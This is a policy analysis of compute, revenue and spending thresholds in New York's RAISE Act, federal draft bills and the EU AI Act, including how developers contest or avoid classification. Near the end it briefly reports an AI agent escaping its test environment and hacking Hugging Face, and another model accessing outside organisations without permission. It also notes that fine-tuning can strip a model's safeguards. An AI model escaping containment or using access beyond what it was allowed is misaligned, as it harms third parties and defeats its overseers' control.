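The RAISE Act's thresholds were originally more complicated. The version that legislators first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computation for its final training run cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the larger model exceeded both thresholds and the smaller one cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to anyone who had trained a covered model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models.

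Dropping the cost floor widened the definition of a frontier model. As computation gets cheaper, more developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and New York can no longer exclude their models for costing too little. The revenue threshold is now the main protection for small companies, but it exempts them only from the heavier duties. A small company with a cheap model above 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the original text and now has the basic ones.

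New York narrowed its law by removing the coverage of distilled models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then spends $20 million distilling it into a smaller model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Under the original text, both would have been frontier models, and the developer would have needed a safety protocol before releasing either. Under the amended text, the smaller model is probably outside the law, unless the regulator treats distillation as a "material modification" of the larger one. If the smaller model keeps most of a dangerous ability, leaving it out is a clear case of under-inclusion, which the original distillation clause addressed.

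That clause mainly covered the smaller models of companies that were already large. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have trained a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because its total spending would have been below $100 million. New York gave up coverage of the leading developers' own compact models but lost little protection against cheap copies made by others.

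The amendments also replaced total spending with revenue, which may matter more. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and spent $500 million on training, but sells almost nothing, would have been a large developer under the original Act. It now has only the basic duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. Legislators also removed a standard that had accompanied the numerical thresholds, a ban on releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

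In return, New York got a law that closely matches California's. A company can use largely the same documents in both states, and a model that counts as a frontier model in one also counts as one in the other. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, so their shared definition has influence well beyond their borders.

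### The federal proposals

In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members proposed similar thresholds in a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and risk reports and to hire federally licensed auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most of its definitions follow the state laws, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold to the lower tier of "frontier developers." A company with a very large model and hardly any sales could then avoid even the basic duties, which the states impose regardless of revenue. The draft could also override the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

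Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial test. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Large developers would publish frameworks and hire auditors every year. For very large developers, licensed organisations would also assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a standard, and unlike a purpose-limited exception, it lets assessors consider a model's usefulness.

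The FRONTIER Act would also let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue or spending thresholds without new legislation, but not lower them. Raising a threshold could correct over-inclusion for a whole group of developers at once. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking account of advances in efficiency. Such advances could be a reason for a lower threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less computation, but only Congress could make that change.

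In October 2026, a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prompted debate over a lower compute threshold. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach start-ups. The objection is plausible if the law has no financial test. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations implies about $7 million for 10^25, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But if the main duties had a revenue threshold of $500 million, lowering the compute threshold would mostly add large companies' smaller models. Start-ups would have only whatever duties the law gave to developers below that revenue threshold. Legislators can therefore protect start-ups without keeping the compute threshold high.

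None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and legislators would have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

### Regulating developers instead of models

If a financial test largely determines which developers a law covers, legislators might drop the compute threshold altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed something close to this. They accepted that laws need proxies but thought that training compute was becoming a bad one. Their main example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved on earlier models partly through reinforcement learning and partly by using more computation when answering each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training had almost certainly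 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

They also expected training compute to become harder to define. Developers now use models to generate training data, and it isn't obvious whether the compute used to generate that data should count, or how to treat failed runs or a model that keeps learning after release. If a model above the threshold helps to discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a strong model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the older model's contribution brings the new one within the law. These questions each have several reasonable answers, and each state might choose a different one. Developers would have a reason to arrange their training around whichever answer was most convenient.

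A test based directly on dangerous abilities would not need a proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a serious problem for any law meant mainly to get developers to investigate and disclose risks.

They also argue that some risks come from a company as a whole and not from any one of its models. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which reaches the compute threshold. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts with the individual product, which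 stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offered a sample test under which the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They expected legislators to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. A spending threshold would also spare small companies and direct scarce government experts to the developers that most need attention. They considered a compute threshold with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. The state laws roughly follow this mixed approach, since their frameworks cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models.

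### Whether a line in dollars works better

Four invented companies show how much depends on the choice of test.

- A start-up has trained a strong model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $140 million. It has had $20 million in revenue in each of the past three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI last year.
- The retailer with the weak shopping assistant paid $80 million for its training run, has $50 billion in revenue and has spent $150 million on AI in three years.
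- An efficient developer has trained a strong model with 9 × 10^25 operations. It earns $2 billion a year and spends $3 billion a year on AI.
- A small laboratory has spent $30 million in total and trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations that is unusually good at cyberattacks.

| Test | Start-up | Retailer | Efficient developer | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Basic duties | Full duties | Outside | Outside |
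| RAISE Act as first passed | Full duties | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developer | Below the "large" tier | Outside | Outside |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside |

The state laws put their heaviest duties on the retailer, whose model is the weakest of the four. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test does best with the first three companies, because it counts a company's total effort on AI, however that effort is divided among models. The advantage is clearest for the efficient developer, which every test that starts from 10^26 operations misses.

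No test in the table covers small laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating large developers might not be enough, and that they did not have "any very good answer" for the remaining risks. They still thought the leading companies would need separate rules, and they recommended heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable defence of regulating large developers first, but their concession implies that a spending threshold can miss a cheap, dangerous model just as a compute threshold can.

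A spending threshold also raises problems of definition. The sample test counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models whose abilities match or surpass typical human cognition. The $1 billion figure is fixed, but deciding which spending counts towards it requires a judgement about aims, which a company with a large research budget and several kinds of AI project could dispute at length. The FRONTIER Act's definition is easier to apply because it counts all spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation. But under it, a developer just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by spending more on safety testing. Few companies will be that close, so the effect is probably small, though a drafter could remove it by excluding security and evaluation from the total.

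Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few developers at the frontier. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act deal with this by adding affiliates' figures to the developer's own. This looks easier to police than counting operations, since companies already keep accounts and auditors already check them.

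Revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending, because it depends on what a company sells and may come long after the model is developed. The state laws also use the previous calendar year's figure. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it released its most dangerous model in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate the figure every month, so companies would not have to wait for a new calendar year to be reclassified, but it would use a three-year period, so a recent increase may take longer to push a company over the threshold.

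Fixed spending thresholds and fixed compute thresholds become outdated in different ways. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed a compute threshold, while a company can build the same model and stay further below a spending threshold. A law that applies only to developers above both thresholds excludes any developer below either one. Applying the law to developers above either threshold would cover the efficient developer in the example, but it would also cover more companies that there is little reason to regulate.

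A revenue threshold works well against one external reason for exceptions, the burden on companies that cannot afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million, as in the earlier worked example, it takes less than 1 percent of the annual revenue of a company above $500 million, but half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million. With small companies exempt from the main duties, legislators have less need for a hardship waiver. The threshold does not address the internal reason for exceptions, because the law still covers harmless models from high-revenue companies and may miss a dangerous model from a smaller one. California's legislators wrote SB 53 partly to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also wrote in the Act's findings that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that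 time".

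## The European threshold that developers can contest

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act lets the developer of a harmless model apply for release from the law's duties. The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, but passing it creates only a rebuttable presumption, which the developer may try to overturn. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also impose the duties on a model below the threshold, so the Act can correct for models the threshold wrongly leaves out as well as those it wrongly covers.

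### What the threshold presumes

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a general-purpose model in the stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

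Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although the Act exempts open-source developers from some of these duties. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

*Article 52*, in the same European Commission edition, lets a developer above the threshold argue that "exceptionally" its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will handle such arguments. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, through its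 AI Office, and it will follow the guidelines when it does.

### From notice to decision

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of training operations before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then, so the notice may be due before any training takes place. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer must keep checking throughout the model's life, because later training also counts. In the notice, the developer gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it estimated that number.

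A developer that contests classification submits its arguments with the notice and has the burden of supporting them. It should include test results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts of those results. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, training methods and expected use of tools.

Officials then consider whether the developer has presented well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" suggests that raising some doubt is not enough and that close cases go against the developer. Like an applicant for an FCC waiver under *WAIT Radio*, the developer faces a high hurdle from the start.

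Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. It gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. The developer's duties continue in the meantime, so it has less reason to make a hopeless application just to postpone them. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a good case may spend months complying needlessly.

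If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the developer is told of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

This kind of exception has several of the safeguards that keep a purpose-limited exception narrow, including a burden of proof on the developer and a way to end the exemption when the facts change. But it includes no commitment to publish the reasons, so a rival might not be able to find out why the Commission exempted a similar model.

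### A model at 1.3 × 10^25

Suppose a developer plans a model with 120 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (120 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 30 percent above the threshold. The developer settles the plan on March 1, so its notice is due by March 15, although training will not start until April.

A developer may expect its model to be mediocre and want to contest the classification before it has a model to test. It can train several much smaller versions, measure how their scores rise with size, and extrapolate. Suppose this gives a forecast of 58 out of 100 on a broad set of tests, where the best model on the market scores 80 and the next five score between 71 and 78.

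The forecast is 13 points below the weakest of those six models. The developer's compute is also only slightly above the threshold, which helps its case because the Commission considers the size of the excess. But forecasts can be wrong, and training after the main run might raise the score. An average could also hide a strength in one field. If the model matched the leaders on cybersecurity but did badly on everything else, the Commission would have to decide whether its capabilities "match" theirs, and the guidelines do not explain how to combine results from different fields. They also do not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how far behind them a model has to be.

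The developer seems to have a good case if its forecast is 58, but would probably lose if the forecast is 70. A one-point gap from the sixth-best model is within the error of most forecasts, so it hardly manifestly calls anything into question.

Training passes 10^25 operations about 77 percent of the way through the run. The extra duties apply from that point unless the Commission has already accepted the developer's arguments. Early notice therefore gives the developer its best chance of avoiding the duties, but its evidence is weakest then. It is unclear whether the developer could try again with real test results, because Article 52 mentions such arguments only as part of the notice.

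Developers may also have a commercial reason not to contest the threshold. To win, a developer has to persuade officials that its model is not among the best, while it may be telling customers that it is. Huawei would have had this problem with Pangu Ultra, because the Commission could have quoted the company's claim that the model was competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

### A comparison that moves

The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, even as the group of "most advanced" models changes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The guidelines add that the bar for high-impact capabilities can move and that officials will compare a model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice.

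In the example, suppose the best model a year earlier had scored 60. A model scoring 58 would then have been close to the top, and its developer would have had a weak case. Now the same model trails by 22 points, and its developer has a good chance of escaping the duties. As the leading models improve, contesting becomes easier for the developer of a model of given ability, even if the law stays the same.

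Contesting the threshold does not necessarily become easier for every model of a given size. Methods improve, so 1.3 × 10^25 operations produce a better model each year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose main training run used just less computation than the threshold, was only about eight months behind the leading American models. If the leaders advance through methods that everyone soon copies, models near the threshold will keep up and their developers will have no stronger case for an exception. If the leaders advance by using far more computation, the gap will widen.

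The moving comparison lets the law focus on the newest models, whose abilities nobody has had time to understand. An older level of ability also arguably becomes less dangerous once defenders can use stronger models. A bank could use this year's best model to find security flaws that last year's best model could exploit.

But a model can still be dangerous after others have overtaken it. In a year or two, a model with Kimi K3's ability to attack networks could be far behind the leaders, and small companies with weak defences would still be exposed to it. The European exception is therefore not quite purpose-limited. It exempts a model for being behind the leaders, which often suggests, but does not prove, that the model is not dangerous.

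The rule is less favorable to older models already in the stricter class. Article 52 gives developers a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated their model by its own decision. It gives no such right to developers whose models entered the class by passing the threshold, even if those models later fall far behind newer ones.

### Why safety measures do not count

The European Commission will not accept a developer's argument that one of the best models is harmless because it refuses dangerous requests and the company watches for misuse. In the Commission's view, a model with these safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The safeguards count towards compliance with that duty.

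The main reason for this is that if good safeguards released a developer from the law, they would also release it from the duty to maintain them. The developer could weaken them the next month to please customers, and the Commission would learn of the change only if the developer reported it. Safeguards can also fail when users find ways around them, and anyone with a downloaded copy of a model may be able to remove them with further training.

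Article 52 refers to a model's "specific characteristics" but does not clearly settle whether these include a strong tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that, to be classified, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would fall into the stricter class even if it could not cause the harm in question. A court might prefer this reading.

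It would be hard to administer, however. Before releasing the developer from its duty to keep testing, officials would have to judge how well the safeguards work against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer with near-perfect guardrails also loses relatively little under the Commission's reading, since it has already done much of what the law requires.

It is less clear what else could show that a leading model poses no systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market and on health, safety or fundamental rights, and to harm that can spread widely through products built on the model. A developer that offered a very capable model to only a handful of customers might argue that the model could not spread harm this way. The guidelines neither accept nor rule out this argument.

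### Models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, by applying the criteria in an annex to the Act. The first criteria listed in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of computation or the estimated cost of training. The Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, call for an "overall assessment" that also considers the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This assessment is a standard rather than a fixed rule, and because it considers "impact" as well as capability, a fairly ordinary model with a very large number of users could qualify.

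Here the Commission must justify its decision. The developer's duties start only when it learns of the decision, so it can't be penalised for what it did before then. After six months the developer may ask for reassessment, but it must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model if the developer failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the developer may be fined.

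*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that works with proteins, could help with some of the steps towards a biological weapon and that the Commission should use its power to designate it. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

Designating a narrow but dangerous model would be difficult, because the stricter class contains only general-purpose models. The guidelines give a weather model trained with 10^24 operations as an example of a model too specialised to count as general-purpose, and officials would have to explain why a protein model is different.

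Read literally, *Article 51* also puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the stricter class, even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and the Commission has made no decision about it. The developer of an unusually efficient model could therefore have the extra duties without having to notify anyone, because for now the guidelines require notice only when a model meets the compute threshold or a separate one for modified models. The Commission could settle the model's status by designating it.

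### The softer line for general-purpose models

The threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Under the Act's standard, a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Many small developers need to know whether their models meet this standard, so the Commission added a number in its guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

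The threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations is roughly the computation used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. By the usual formula, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its public consultation, but raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

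This criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does only one job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do many jobs. The developer makes this judgement itself, without having to apply for an exception, and the Commission may disagree later.

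Schauer would call the 10^23 figure a rule of thumb, because officials set it aside whenever it conflicts with the definition behind it. They have little choice, since the figure appears only in the guidelines, which cannot change the Act's definition, whereas the 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself. Most models are clearly above or below the 10^23 figure, so it still spares their developers from studying what "significant generality" means. Mistakes are also less serious here, because a model that only just counts as general-purpose carries documentation and copyright duties but not the extra duties for systemic risk.

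### Companies that modify other companies' models

Many companies train existing models further, and the Commission does not want every one of them to take on a developer's duties. A company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission again uses a compute threshold, which is met when the company's own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

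The threshold is relative because the same extra training takes more computation on a bigger model. Training on another trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations for a model with 10 billion parameters, and ten times as many for one with 100 billion. A fixed threshold would have treated companies that modify large models more strictly than companies that do the same extra training on smaller ones.

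The original developer may keep its training compute secret. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 operations modifying a model with systemic risk whose original training took 3 × 10^25. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is a third of that, or 10^25, and the modification falls below it. If the original developer hasn't disclosed the figure and the company can't estimate it, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for systemic risk.

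The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present. The threshold can also miss some dangerous changes. A company may be able to remove a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning, which would fall far below the threshold but might greatly change the model's systemic risk. The Commission could still apply the broader test because the threshold is only indicative, but the guidelines do not state an exception for small, dangerous changes as they do for small, general models.

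When the original developer continues to work on a model, the Commission counts all of that work as part of the same model's lifecycle. This may include a smaller model that a company distils from its own larger one, a category that New York removed from its law.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, require developers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers when these are not enough. Outside groups urged it to be bolder. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of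 the organisations behind a public letter, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions were about copyright. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, one set of requests went to companies that had not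 published summaries of their training data, and another covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models in use.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

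All of this concerns how developers carry out their duties and gives little indication of how the Commission would treat a developer that disputes having those duties. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published such a list, a designation, or a decision on a contested classification. Developers may have contested classifications in private, or none may have thought it worthwhile. Until the Commission publishes a decision, nobody outside it can say how hard it is to contest a classification successfully.

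The AI Office's capacity to judge contests is also uncertain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, which is one reason for the continuing debate over raising it. If even a quarter of these models' developers contested the threshold, the same small unit would have to review forecasts and test results while also investigating hacking incidents.

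### Whether the design creates uncertainty

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty permanent. According to Carey, legislators did not know what general-purpose models might do and used "systemic risk" as a label for that ignorance. The term comes from finance, where it refers to the well-documented danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. The Act's version ranges from weapons to the erosion of democracy, and much of it is speculative. In Carey's view, the law leaves developers to work out what the risks are, and its thresholds do not tell them clearly in advance whether the systemic-risk rules will apply to them.

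Carey also criticises the all-or-nothing classification. The Act sorts AI applications into several levels of risk, but a general-purpose model either has systemic risk or does not. In the example above, the developer with a forecast of 70 would enter the same class as the company whose model scores 80. The guidelines soften this a little because precautions should be proportionate to the risk, so the weaker model may need fewer.

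The complaint about thresholds is only partly convincing, because a developer whose planned run is far from 10^25 can tell at once whether it has to notify the Commission. The uncertainty falls mainly on developers seeking an exemption, and they are no worse off than under a law without exceptions. Carey's criticism applies better to "most advanced", which nobody has defined, and to the efficient developer below the threshold whose model matches the leading ones. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by adopting benchmarks, as the Act allows. But in early 2026 it postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk and prioritized reviewing the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

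Others see the open terms as a strength. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, points out that legislators rewrote the original proposal as the technology changed and deliberately left the detailed duties to a code of practice. Uuk presents this as evidence that lawmakers can keep up. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that open terms are better suited to defining the duties than to deciding who has them, because many companies need to answer that second question cheaply.

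The presumption is a reasonable compromise on that question. It gives most developers a quick answer and requires the few who object to produce the evidence, which the Commission lacks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported combining a revised threshold with a way to rebut the presumption. A higher threshold would exempt many models at once, and developers of harmless models still above it could then contest the presumption individually. But handling these contests well depends on officials who can tell a weak model from a strong one whose developer chose tests that make it look weak, and on published reasons that other developers can read.

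## Exemptions and waivers beyond the compute thresholds

A developer contesting the 10^25 presumption has to give the European Commission evidence about a particular model. Most other relief in AI law works differently. Some exemptions cover a whole class in advance, one lets companies exempt themselves, and a US Senate bill would let companies apply to have federal rules suspended. Each can be judged by whether the reason for it is internal (the danger is absent) or external (another value prevails), and by whether its wording covers only the cases that reason justifies.

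### Open-source models

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. The developer must publish the model's parameters, along with information about its architecture and use, and may not charge for the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

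A developer that qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties mostly because companies that build on a model need documentation when they can't see inside it, as is usually the case, and publishing the model largely solves that problem. Publication doesn't reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the Act keeps the duties on copyright and training data. The reasoning applies less well to the documentation that regulators would otherwise get, which includes the amount of computation and energy used in training, because nobody can read those figures off the published parameters. An official who wants to know whether an open model was trained with just under 10^25 operations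 therefore has to ask the developer.

The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. A developer that publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could skip the documentation. If it then trains the model further, to 1.1 × 10^25, and publishes the new version, it has the full duties for that version. Being able to inspect a model does not stop anyone from using it to attack a network, and publication makes its safeguards easier to remove. Legislators also wanted to encourage open-source development, an external reason for the exemption, but did not let it outweigh systemic risk.

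The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, makes a similar distinction for suppliers. Companies that publish free tools or components need not sign agreements to help the makers of high-risk systems that use them, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

### Research and defence

The AI Act does not apply to models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing on any model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The recitals cite freedom of science and support for innovation, which are reasons unrelated to risk. The exception for real-world tests suggests that legislators also assumed laboratory work puts few people at risk.

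Because of the word "solely", the research exclusion ends when a hospital starts treating patients with a model, but not when the model turns out to be dangerous. If a university builds a protein model that could help someone design a toxin, and uses it only for research, the model stays outside the Act however capable it is. That follows from the external reason, but it leaves officials to find another law to deal with the danger. The pre-market exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that developers must give notice of a very large model before they train it.

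The defence exclusion covers AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main reason is what Schauer called jurisdiction. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion does not depend on how dangerous a military system is.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion in practice. If an army lends its image-analysis system to a rescue agency for two weeks after a flood, the Act applies to the rescue work, and the agency has to make sure the system meets any duties that apply to that use. This could be difficult if the developer never wrote the documents that a civilian product needs. A company that sells the same system to the army and the police has to comply from the start, though the army's own use stays outside the Act. The wording therefore closely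 matches the reason for the exclusion. However, it refers only to AI systems, while the research exclusion refers to systems and models. A company that trained a very large model for a defence ministry would therefore have to argue that the exclusion extends to the model inside the system.

American state laws contain narrower exclusions. New York exempts academic research at the state's own universities and at Empire AI, so its exemption depends on the institution rather than only on the purpose of the research, as in Europe. Neither danger nor the freedom of science explains treating a New York university differently from one in Boston. The exemption probably matters little for now, because few universities can afford 10^26 operations.

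California's SB 53 has no research exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form without a foundation model, because the model adds little to the danger. Developers can leave these risks out of their assessments, but the law still covers their models, so a company that supplies the Pentagon must publish a safety framework.

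### Providers who exempt themselves

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by their use, regardless of training compute. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has duties concerning matters such as data quality and human oversight. Because the list depends on a system's intended purpose, it catches some trivial tools. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk if the system is meant to do one of the following:

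- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment on the high-risk list.

The European Commission reads these grounds narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Software for a visa office may scan documents, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Labelling a document "useful" or "less useful" is more than a procedural task. Software may point out a contradiction in a finished report but may not propose a substantially different conclusion. It may show a benefits officer the relevant law but may not recommend how to decide the case.

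The reason for the exception is internal, because a system that does not materially influence a decision is unlikely to do much harm through it. But in the Commission's reading, the provider has to show only that the system meets one of the four grounds, not that it is safe. A system that meets one qualifies even if some risk remains, while a harmless system that meets none stays on the list. Like the EPA's list of tonnages, the grounds make the exception easier to use but lead to the errors of any fixed rule.

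The European Commission also says that a provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve its output. Splitting a recruitment system into modules that each look procedural doesn't exempt it either, because officials will judge the combined system. They will also judge AI agents that work together as a combined system.

A listed system that profiles people can't use the exception on any of the four grounds. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A customs tool that rates shipments by their route and contents does not profile anyone. Software that looks for odd patterns in a company's hiring decisions might meet the third ground, but it can't use the exception if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

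This fixed limit covers some harmless profiling, but it is useful because providers judge their own products. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has an incentive to call the ranking "preparatory", and the profiling rule makes that argument irrelevant. The rule still requires some judgement, because whether sorting people by age or height counts as profiling depends on its purpose.

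Unlike a developer that contests the compute presumption, a provider that relies on Article 6(3) does not have to wait for a decision. It only has to write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it. National authorities can ask for the assessment later, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This saves officials from reviewing every minor office tool, but they have to find the mistakes themselves. The arrangement is easier to defend here than it would be for frontier models because the loss from wrongly exempting a document sorter (*L* in the earlier worked example) is usually small.

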